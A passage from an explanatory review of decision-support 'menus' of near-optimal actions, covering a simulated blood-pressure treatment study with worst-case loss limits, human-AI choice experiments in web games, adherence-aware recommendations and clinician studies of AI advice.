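A regression on age, sex, race, smoking and diabetes predicts each patient's systolic pressure, total cholesterol and HDL for the next ten years. Around each central forecast c, Song and Marrero place a band from L to U, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the forecast distribution. A parameter z between −1 and 1 then selects a path within the band:

value = c (U/c)^z, if z is positive

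value = c (L/c)^|z|, if z is negative

If the forecast for year ten is 140 and the band runs from 96 to 184, the path with z = 0.5 reaches about 160. Each risk factor has its own z, which stays the same in all future years, so a patient whose blood pressure is above the forecast in one year is above it in every later year. Today's measurements are assumed to be exact.

In year ten, the median band for systolic pressure extends about 44 mmHg on either side of the forecast. The calculation combines uncertainty about the average trend with twice the variance of individuals around the regression line. Doubling the variance is correct only if a patient's deviation from the line today is unrelated to the deviation in later years. But people with high blood pressure for their age usually still have it a few years later, so the bands are probably wider than necessary. If the two deviations had a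 correlation of 0.5, the individual part of the variance would halve, and a band that depended mainly on it would shrink from 44 to about 31 mmHg on either side.

With drug effects held fixed, the three risk factors affect the outcome only through each year's untreated risk. Song and Marrero therefore build the cells for their certificates mainly around a single risk score, which is easier than dividing up all combinations of three parameters.

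### A limit of eleven days

The loss limit is 0.03 QALYs, or about eleven days in full health, relative to the best plan for the same forecast. It applies from every year and every health state in which the patient is alive.

The number comes from the Health Utilities Index, which uses a questionnaire to score quality of life on the same scale from death to full health. Researchers consider a difference of 0.03 between average scores clinically important, and estimates of the smallest important difference range from 0.02 to 0.04. Song and Marrero imagine a difference of 0.03 that lasts for one year.

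This conversion is a judgment call, because the index describes health at one time and the limit applies to a lifetime total. A difference of 0.03 in each of ten years would add up to 0.26 QALYs after discounting, so the limit is strict by that standard.

### How many patients keep a choice

| Result | Survey patients | Adults represented (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified menus with a choice | 2,283 | 29.99 | 93.6% |
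| A certified plan with one treatment throughout | 17 | 0.24 | 0.7% |
| Proof that no safe plan exists | 96 | 1.10 | 3.4% |
| Undecided | 47 | 0.70 | 2.2% |

The true share of adults who could have safe menus with a choice is between 93.6% and 96.6%, because some patients in the second and fourth rows may also have them. The undecided cases are close, since Song and Marrero found a plan that loses at most 0.035 QALYs for all 47 patients. Of the original 66.5 million adults, 45% have a certified choice, because the rules on admissible treatments leave more than half with nothing to choose.

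For the median adult with a certified choice, the menus contain an average of 3.45 treatments and offer more than one treatment in 35 of the 60 combinations of living health state and year. Both figures weight all 60 combinations equally, although everyone starts with no cardiovascular history and only ten combinations cover that state. The first visit is a better guide to what most patients would notice. About 73% of adults with certified menus have more than one admissible treatment at that visit, and the menus preserve a choice for 98.9% of this group. Adults whose menus offer no choice at the first visit have one in later years or other health states.

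To measure the effect of ignoring the uncertainty, Song and Marrero built menus from the central forecasts alone, with the same limit. These menus are safe across all the forecasts for only 0.2% of adults. For the rest, they computed the loss in 27 models, which combine low, central and high values of the three risk factors. The largest loss, measured from a start in good health, has a median of 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit, and exceeds 0.55 QALYs for a quarter of these adults.

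Part of this loss comes from the wrong forecast rather than the freedom to choose. A single plan that is optimal for the central forecast would also do badly if the patient's blood pressure turned out 44 points higher. The comparison shows that the central forecast is a poor basis for menus, but not how much of the loss comes from a wrong forecast and how much from a poor choice.

### Who loses the choice

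For each blood-pressure group, the table shows the share of adults with a certified choice and the number of doses an example patient would take in the first year under three ways of choosing from the menu. Each example patient has roughly the middle cardiovascular risk among those in the group with a certified choice.

| Systolic pressure today | Adults with a certified choice | Doses for the most QALYs | Fewest doses | Doses for the fewest later changes |
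|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120–129 | 99.4% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 130–139 | 94.7% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 140–159 | 79.6% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 160 or more | 89.3% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The patients most likely to lose the choice have moderately high blood pressure but a low overall risk, often because they are young. Among adults with a systolic pressure of 140–159 and a yearly risk below 0.5%, only 64% have a certified choice, and 19% provably have no safe plan. At the same blood pressure but a higher risk, 97% have a choice.

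The forecasts differ most for these low-risk patients. Among adults with no safe plan, the best treatment averages 0.95 doses a year if all three risk factors develop favourably and 3.47 if they develop unfavourably. For higher-risk adults with many admissible treatments, the averages are 3.39 and 3.95, so similar treatment works in both cases.

A rough calculation shows how this disagreement can lead to losses that reach the limit of 0.03 QALYs. One of the sensitivity analyses assumes a burden of 0.002 QALYs per standard dose per year. Under that assumption, a patient taking two and a half unnecessary doses from the second year to the tenth would lose about 0.04 QALYs. Those doses would offset part of the loss by preventing a few events, but too little treatment could cause a much larger loss if the risk turned out to be high. For these patients, no intermediate amount of treatment keeps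 both losses within the limit.

### What a preference costs

Song and Marrero compared several ways of choosing from the certified menus, using the central forecast.

| Way of choosing | Average cost in QALYs | Expected treatment changes in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Most QALYs | 0 | 4.0 |
| Fewest drugs at each visit | 0.0030 | 3.4 |
| Fewest changes of treatment | 0.0023 | 2.4 |
| Worst permitted choices | 0.0062 | Not reported |

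A patient who always chooses the fewest drugs loses the equivalent of about one day in full health on average. During the ten years, this patient gains slightly from the lower treatment burden, but poorer health afterwards outweighs the gain. The worst permitted choices lose an average of 0.0067 QALYs compared with the best plan for the central forecast, less than a quarter of the limit. The menus must also be safe under much less favourable forecasts, so they leave a margin when the central forecast is right.

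Many patients could also avoid a class of drug they dislike. Garcia and colleagues note that doctors often choose between classes based on side effects, such as leg swelling, and that the classes differ little in effectiveness. Of the adults with certified menus, 95% could avoid thiazides throughout the plan, but only 15% could avoid ARBs. In the original model, ARBs reduce risk the most, and the best plans use them most often.

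Under the central forecast, even the worst permitted choices gain an average of 0.066 QALYs, or 24 days, over the 2017 US guidelines, and the best gain 0.072. In the original study, the optimal plan gained about 3,262 QALYs per 100,000 people over the same guidelines, or 0.033 per person, but that average includes the many adults who need no treatment. Dividing the same total among only the 30 million people with certified menus gives about 0.072 per person.

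Both studies use nearly the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The gain comes largely from treating people whom the guidelines leave untreated, since the guidelines recommend drugs for mildly raised blood pressure only when overall risk is high. Whether those people would benefit depends on how accurate the model's assumptions are about drug effects and the burden of taking pills.

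### What the forecasts leave out

The model's health states record heart attacks and strokes but not blood pressure, so the menu for year six is the same whether the patient's systolic pressure has risen to 180 or fallen to 100. A doctor would measure it and adjust the treatment. The study instead requires a ten-year plan that ignores all later measurements, and compares it with a plan made with full knowledge of them. This is a harder task than doctors face, and it probably makes the menus smaller than necessary and exaggerates the number of patients with no safe plan.

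A clinic could recompute the menus each year from new measurements, but the guarantee would not carry over automatically. If every calculation started with a fresh limit of 0.03 QALYs, a doctor's choices could lose up to that amount each year, and the losses would again add up, to as much as 0.26 QALYs over ten years. To keep the guarantee, the clinic would have to reduce the limit by the amount earlier choices had already used.

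In other respects the range of forecasts is too narrow. Each risk factor stays on one side of its forecast, so no model describes a patient whose blood pressure is above forecast for five years and then drops below it after a change of diet. The bands are also not calibrated to contain all the risk factors in every year. If each band contained the true value 95% of the time, and misses were independent across the three risk factors, at least one risk factor would fall outside its band for 14% of patients in any given year. The 93.6% is the share of adults for whom certified menus exist, not the probability that the limit holds for an actual patient.

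The risk equation also adds uncertainty. Song and Marrero hold its coefficients fixed. In addition, 313 of the 4,590 patients have values, at the start or later in the forecast, outside the ranges for which the equation was designed.

### Drug effects and admissible treatments

The main analysis also holds drug effects fixed at the values for the central forecast. In the model, drugs lower high blood pressure by more than they lower normal blood pressure. For an ACE inhibitor, the drop in systolic pressure is

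D = 8.5 + 0.1 (S − 154)

The formula gives a drop of 7.1 mmHg at a forecast of 140, 11.5 at 184 and 2.7 at 96. The main analysis uses 7.1 for all three, so it understates the drugs' effect when blood pressure turns out high and overstates it when blood pressure turns out low. Correcting this would probably make the best treatment differ even more between forecasts.

The rules on admissible treatments also use only the central forecast. A menu can include a drug because it would lower a forecast blood pressure of 140 to 133, even though some of the models forecast 96 before any treatment. The certificate limits the loss in QALYs as the model calculates it, but it does not check whether the treatment would still be admissible under the other models' forecasts.

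Song and Marrero removed both simplifications in a sensitivity analysis of 244 patients, the same patients they used to test statistically chosen menus. They recalculated drug effects for each forecast, let diastolic pressure vary too, and kept only treatments admissible under every forecast. For 233 patients, at least one health state and year had no such treatment. Of the remaining 11, one had certified menus that offered a choice, and the other ten cases were undecided.

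The result follows largely from combining wide bands with strict rules. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure could be anywhere from 96 to 184. At 96, every drug would push it further below 120, so the only admissible option is to leave the patient untreated. At 184, leaving the patient untreated is inadmissible as long as any drug meets the rules. No option is admissible at both pressures, however well or badly the drugs work. A doctor who could measure the patient's blood pressure would not have this problem.

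The analysis therefore shows little about the effect of uncertain drug responses alone. The recalculated effects change only because blood pressure changes, and the formulas that connect the two stay fixed. The models do not account for patients who respond unusually well or badly to a drug, or for errors in the trial estimates behind the formulas.

### Other sensitivity analyses

Song and Marrero used the same 244 patients for the other tests, so the counts again do not represent the population. Patients missing from a row have a certified plan that uses one treatment throughout.

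| Change to the main analysis | Certified choice | Undecided | No safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 3 | 7 |
| Bands half as wide | 244 | 0 | 0 |
| Bands twice as wide | 155 | 82 | 7 |
| Limit of 0.05 QALYs | 243 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% coronary events, 40% strokes | 198 | 43 | 0 |
| No further change of health state after an event | 241 | 3 | 0 |
| No QALYs for years after an event | 212 | 24 | 0 |
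| No QALYs after year ten | 229 | 15 | 0 |

Each row gives a minimum for the number of patients with a certified choice. Most of the changed versions had less computing time than the main analysis, so part of the drop from 234 to 198 may reflect unfinished searches. Halving the width of the bands gives all 244 patients a choice, so better forecasts, or bands that account for how stable a person's blood pressure is, could help the patients who now have none.

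Other tests replaced the drug classes with generic drugs that all work equally well. With standard and half doses, there were 21 options. Over five years, at least 230 of the 232 patients with more than one admissible treatment had a choice. Over ten years, when losses have longer to add up, at least 188 of 240 did.

Allowing only standard doses leaves six options, and at least 173 patients had a choice over ten years. Among them, the median patient's menu averaged 1.27 treatments, compared with 1.98 when half doses were available. Much of the choice in the main analysis may therefore be between similar drugs rather than stronger and weaker treatment, though this is still useful to a patient who has trouble with side effects.

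### What clinical use would require

The comparison with guidelines is already out of date. The American Heart Association's *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* replaced the 2017 version and bases treatment decisions on PREVENT, a newer set of risk equations. TCTMD's *New ACC/AHA Hypertension Guidelines Still Urge Early Treatment but With Some Twists* reports that the guideline recommends these over the long-used pooled cohort equations. Song and Marrero use a revised version of the older equations. Switching to PREVENT could change both the menus and the gain over guidelines, particularly for the low-risk patients for whom the forecasts differ. Song and Marrero suggest combining several risk calculators to represent this uncertainty.

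Computing time is another obstacle. The main analysis allowed up to 12 hours per patient for adding treatments to the menus and up to another 12 hours for checking the result. A hospital could run such calculations overnight for a few patients, but not during an appointment.

Song and Marrero call for forecast ranges that hold jointly across risk factors and years, and for models in which drug responses and admissible treatments vary. They also want models of patients with several chronic conditions whose treatments may compete. The current model's event rates match national figures, and clinicians reviewed its logic, but all the reported health gains are simulated. Song and Marrero propose a prospective study of how clinicians use the alternatives and how their choices affect care. They also suggest ranking the options by the patient's preferences, because a long list of drug combinations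 may be hard to use.

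## What people do with a set of options

The blood-pressure study calculated how much treatment benefit would be lost through simulated habits, such as always taking the fewest drugs, but no doctor or patient chose from its sets of options. Finding out whether people choose well requires an experiment. The clearest evidence about repeated decisions comes from two games, one involving a search for words in Wikipedia and the other a simulated forest fire. The evidence from doctors is weaker and comes mostly from single decisions.

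### Hints in a Wikipedia game

Milani Fard and Pineau would have preferred to test their menus on physicians, but such studies are costly and hard to organise, so they built a web game. The player gets a target word, such as "marriage", and tries to reach as many pages containing it as possible in ten attempts. On each page, the player may click any word. The game then searches a schools edition of Wikipedia for that word together with a keyword from the page, and opens one of the top eight results at random.

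To turn the game into an MDP, the researchers used a statistical method that grouped pages by the words they share into 20 topics, each with a list of 20 typical keywords. The state is the topic of the current page, and an action is to click a word from one of the 20 lists. Reaching a page with the target word earns a reward of 1, and any other page earns 0. The researchers estimated the model from 200,000 transitions, recorded by a program that clicked keywords at random. This gave an average of 500 observations for each of the 400 state-action pairs, roughly ten times as many as the depression trial could have provided.

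The researchers compared three ways of playing. In one, the computer clicked a random keyword from the list that the best policy selected. In another, people recruited online played without help. In the third, people played while the game highlighted the words on a menu with a loss limit of 10%. The researchers computed this menu with the kind of method they used for depression treatment. The table gives the average number of hits, with the number of players in brackets.

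| Target word | Computer | People alone | People with hints | p-value for the effect of hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 (86) | 2.63 (86) | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 (67) | 5.61 (97) | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 (98) | 4.39 (83) | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 (92) | 3.42 (123) | 0.46 |

For "marriage", "military" and "book", people with hints did better than both the computer and people without hints. The hints raised the number of hits by 36%, 15% and 20% respectively. The model for "animal" was weak, and the computer scored well below people playing alone. Hints made no significant difference for that word, which Milani Fard and Pineau attribute to the weak model. Players with hints were 7 to 11 seconds faster on average for three of the words, but 4 seconds slower for "book".

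The researchers tried seven target words but could collect enough data for only four. After a standard correction for testing four words, the results for "marriage" and "book" remain significant, but the one for "military" does not.

The experiment shows that hints from a reasonably good model can help people, but it does not test the worst-case guarantee. Players could ignore the highlighted words, and the paper does not report how often they did. The experiment also had no group that saw only the computer's single best action, so it does not show whether several options helped people more than one good suggestion would have.

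### Narrowing the choice in a wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in which players had to choose from the menu. The game is played on a 10 × 10 map of a forest with some tiles on fire. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, which is lost but can no longer spread the fire. A fire left alone burns out after three turns.

Meanwhile, each burning tile sets fire to each healthy neighbour with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on how many trees the neighbour has. If that probability is 50%, a healthy tile with two burning neighbours catches fire 75% of the time. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

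The researchers trained a neural network on 150,000 simulated games to score every burning tile. In the experiment, players could select only the tiles on the menu, and the game faded out the rest. The menus ranged from very few burning tiles to all of them, in which case players had no help. The 1,600 participants played ten games each, and the best-scoring tenth received double pay.

With the best menu size, people earned an average reward 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI. The reward is minus one for every tile that catches fire, so these percentages are reductions in the number of tiles burned. If people alone lost 40 tiles per game, people with menus would lose about 28.1 and the AI about 28.8. Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore comes from the AI, and the players add a little.

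The advantage over the AI may be even smaller than 2.31%. The researchers picked the best menu size using the same games in which they measured its advantage, and the highest of many noisy averages tends to be too high. They did find an advantage at several neighbouring sizes, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is due to chance.

### One number that sets the size of the menu

The menu contains the actions whose scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are within ε of the top score after a small random boost. It includes every action at ε = 1 and little more than the AI's first choice at ε = 0.

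Suppose four burning tiles have rescaled scores of 1, 0.95, 0.89 and 0. With the size of boost used in the experiment, the chance that the third tile is on the menu changes as follows:

| ε | Chance that the third tile is on the menu |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.3% |
| 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 32% |
| 0.11 | 100% |

The boost makes the menus and people's average results change gradually as ε increases, which makes it easier to search for the best ε. Without it, the chance would jump from 0 to 100% at 0.11.

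Because of the rescaling, the loss that ε permits varies from turn to turn. Choosing the worst tile instead of the best might lose 1 more tile in expectation in one turn and 20 more in another. A menu with ε = 0.1 would permit an expected loss of 0.1 tiles in the first case and 2 tiles in the second. The rule therefore permits larger losses when the choice matters more. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that a separate ε for each state might work better.

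### Finding the best menu size

The best value of ε depends on how people choose, so finding it requires letting people play. Straitouri and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each value of ε corresponds to a machine, and each game gives one payoff.

There are infinitely many values to try, but nearby ones give similar results. The researchers prove that the average payoff is Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant L, the average payoffs at ε and ε′ differ by at most L × |ε − ε′|. A very poor result at one value therefore rules out its neighbours too. The algorithm uses this as follows:

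1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Let people play several games at the midpoint of each interval, and average the results.
3. Discard an interval if its average is worse than the best by more than (2 + L/2) times the interval's length.
4. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat with more games per interval, until the budget of games runs out.

In the researchers' test, each midpoint gets 4 games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. Later rounds cover only the intervals that are still promising.

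The test used the recorded games instead of new players. For the same number of games, the algorithm found better values of ε than a method that divided the games evenly among 100 values. One run shown in the paper had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as the participants had played, so it must have reused some results, which a hospital could not do with its patients.

The proof also gives little assurance about this test. With the experiment's random boost and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires L to be at least about 1.6 million, but the test used 150. A smaller L makes the algorithm discard intervals sooner, possibly including the one with the best ε. The theorem's upper bound on the probability that the algorithm fails is also above 100% with these numbers of games. The reason to trust the algorithm is therefore that it worked well on the recorded data.

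### A good average without a worst-case guarantee

If the tuning of ε works, menus should do at least as well on average as either the person or the AI alone, because the range of ε includes letting the person decide and letting the AI decide. An invented example shows how menus can do better than both.

Suppose every decision offers a good action worth 10, a fair one worth 8 and a bad one worth 0. The AI always ranks the bad action last, but 40% of the time it ranks the fair one above the good one. If it decides alone, it averages 9.2. A person deciding alone picks the good action 70% of the time, the fair one 10% and the bad one 20%, for an average of 7.8.

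A menu of the AI's top two actions removes the bad one. If the person still picks the good action seven times as often as the fair one, the average is 9.75. The menu prevents the person's worst mistakes, and the person corrects some of the AI's smaller ones. Something similar probably happened in the wildfire game, where the AI received the same game state that the players saw, so the players had no private information to add.

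The average of 9.75 depends on who is choosing. A person who always picks the fair action gets 8, less than the AI would have achieved alone. If the AI occasionally offered the bad action, a person who preferred it would get 0 on those occasions. Tuning would not prevent this as long as most people chose well, because it is based only on the average. Such losses add up over a series of decisions, as they do with any list of near-best actions.

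The best ε also depends on who took part in the tuning. Experts might benefit from larger menus than beginners, so a hospital that tuned its menus on specialists could not assume that the same menus would suit trainees. Straitouri and colleagues say that their method would need to account for safety and fairness before anyone used it for high-stakes decisions.

### Advice for people who only sometimes follow it

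A game can disable the excluded actions, but a hospital usually can't stop doctors from prescribing something that is not on the menu. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, ask what software should recommend to someone who follows only part of its advice. They assume that the person takes the recommended action with probability θ, called the adherence level, and otherwise does what they have always done. Writing b(s) for the habitual action in state s, the best recommendation solves

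V(s) = max over a of [ θ Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) Q(s, b(s)) ]

Both Q values are for a person who keeps mixing advice and habit in the same way at later steps. The equation describes an ordinary MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages of those for the recommended and habitual actions, so a standard solver can handle it. At θ = 1, the equation becomes the usual Bellman equation.

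Accounting for adherence can change the advice completely. In one example, current practice has a value of 0.50 and the best policy has a value of 0.55. The first step of the best policy leads to a state that never occurs under current practice. This step is like a new treatment that the doctor isn't used to prescribing. The doctor's habit in that state is harmful, so the new treatment works only if the doctor also follows the next recommendation.

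A doctor who follows 90% of the recommendations achieves 0.455, less than one who ignores them all. With these numbers, the software should recommend the new treatment only to doctors who follow more than 95% of its advice, and current practice to the rest.

Partial adherence can also help. If the doctor's habit in the new state is better than the software's recommendation there, a doctor who follows half the advice achieves 0.775, more than either policy achieves alone. This can happen only if the software's policy is not optimal.

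Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice computed for the correct adherence level θ and the correct habits never does worse on average than current practice. If θ is known only to lie within a range, the most cautious approach is to plan for its lowest value, so analysts need only a reliable lower limit on θ.

Their numerical tests used simulated people. In a model of machine maintenance, ignoring partial adherence reduced the total reward by up to 13.34% when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. In a simple health model with three drug doses, the largest reduction was 6.52% when the habit was always giving the low dose, 0.97% for the medium dose and almost nothing for the high dose. The benefit of modelling adherence therefore depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice.

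### What to assume about the person choosing

A worst-case bound holds however a person chooses from the set of options. It requires no data on past choices, and it protects patients equally whether their doctor's preferences are typical or unusual. But it can exclude options that would do little harm in practice.

The diabetes example shows the trade-off. Suppose a hospital sets a loss limit of 0.02 years of healthy life for a patient whose blood sugar is out of control. If the doctor prescribes tablets every time, the patient loses 0.07 years, so a hospital using the worst-case calculation would not allow tablets. If records show that the doctor prescribes tablets at only one in five such visits, the expected loss is about 0.012 years, and a hospital that trusted these records could offer both treatments.

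The same record can be misleading if it combines several doctors. One doctor in five might always prescribe tablets while the other four never do. The overall share would still be 20%, but that doctor's patients would lose 0.07 years. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that their model covers people who decide at random whether to follow the advice, as long as each decision is independent of earlier ones. They leave open whether it covers random differences between people that persist over time. Such lasting preferences are the main reason for planning for the worst case.

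Their model also assumes that whether a doctor ignores advice is unrelated to what the patient needs. A doctor who overrides a recommendation because of something the patient said may do better than the model predicts. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode a software tool 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. But overriding helped for products with growing sales, where the software had little past data.

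Adherence is also hard to estimate. When the advice matches the person's habit, the record does not show whether they followed the advice. People may also trust the software more or less as they gain experience with it, which changes θ.

The worst-case approach makes one assumption about behaviour, that the person chooses from the menu. If a doctor prescribes something else, the guarantee no longer applies. Adherence-aware advice allows for this, but recommends only one action at a time. Analysts could combine the two by requiring every set of menus to meet a worst-case limit, then using data on past choices to pick among the many sets that do.

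Researchers face a similar question with conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use such a set is not fully defined. For example, a set of three diagnoses does not show whether one is far more likely than the others.

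People can still benefit from these sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial comparing conformal sets, which grow when the software is less certain, with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets. This suggests that the size of a set can itself be useful information. But in these tasks one answer did not affect the next, so small losses could not add up.

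### How clinicians respond

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose the next treatment for four patients from hospital records, with varying help from an AI sepsis model much like the one Tang and colleagues used. The clinicians had no AI help for the first patient. For the second, they saw one recommendation in words, and for the third, they also saw which measurements had influenced the recommendation. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation, five treatments ranked by the AI's score, and how often other clinicians had given each one.

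The clinicians' choices matched the AI's top recommendation about 42% of the time regardless of how the software presented it, and 33% of the time when they saw no recommendation. With 24 decisions per version, the difference is about two decisions. The researchers deliberately chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with usual practice, so agreement would probably be higher for ordinary patients.

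Clinicians rated cases where they saw five options about one point harder, on a seven-point scale, than cases without AI. But everyone saw the four versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the ratings. Several clinicians liked being able to compare the expected outcomes of different treatments.

Half of the clinicians accepted part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed the rest, for instance by giving the fluids now and waiting to see whether the patient needed the vasopressor. Menus do not allow for this. Suppose a menu permits either a lot of fluid with no vasopressor or a little fluid with a high dose of vasopressor. A clinician who takes the fluid from the first option and the vasopressor from the second has chosen a treatment that is not on the menu, and the worst-case guarantee does not cover it.

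Doctors also seem to want control over how software weighs the options. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, asked 22 physicians to choose among five antidepressants for three fictional patients. For one patient, the predicted chance of remission was similar for all five drugs, from 39% to 46%, but the risk of weight gain ranged from 1.2% to 50%. Menus are meant for near-ties like this, because the best choice depends on how much the patient minds each side effect.

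The software either showed only these probabilities, ranked the drugs using weights that experts had set, or let the physicians set the weights themselves. The physicians rated the last version most useful, at an average of 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for the probabilities alone and 3.41 for the experts' weights. They changed 6 of 18 original choices (33%) when they set the weights, 5 of 19 (26%) when they saw only probabilities, and 3 of 19 (16%) with the experts' weights. With so few choices, the differences between these percentages could easily be due to chance. The study also can't show whether the new choices were better, because the patients were fictional.

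No published study appears to have tested how clinicians choose from computed menus of treatments when they make repeated choices for the same patient. The closest example may be Aifred, a tool for treating depression. *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support* describes how the tool estimates the chance of remission for specific treatments and gives guidance at each visit, while leaving the clinician free to choose any treatment. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of support in a randomised trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*. But a trial of the whole tool can't show how well clinicians choose from a restricted set, or how much worse patients would do if clinicians repeatedly chose a slightly worse treatment.
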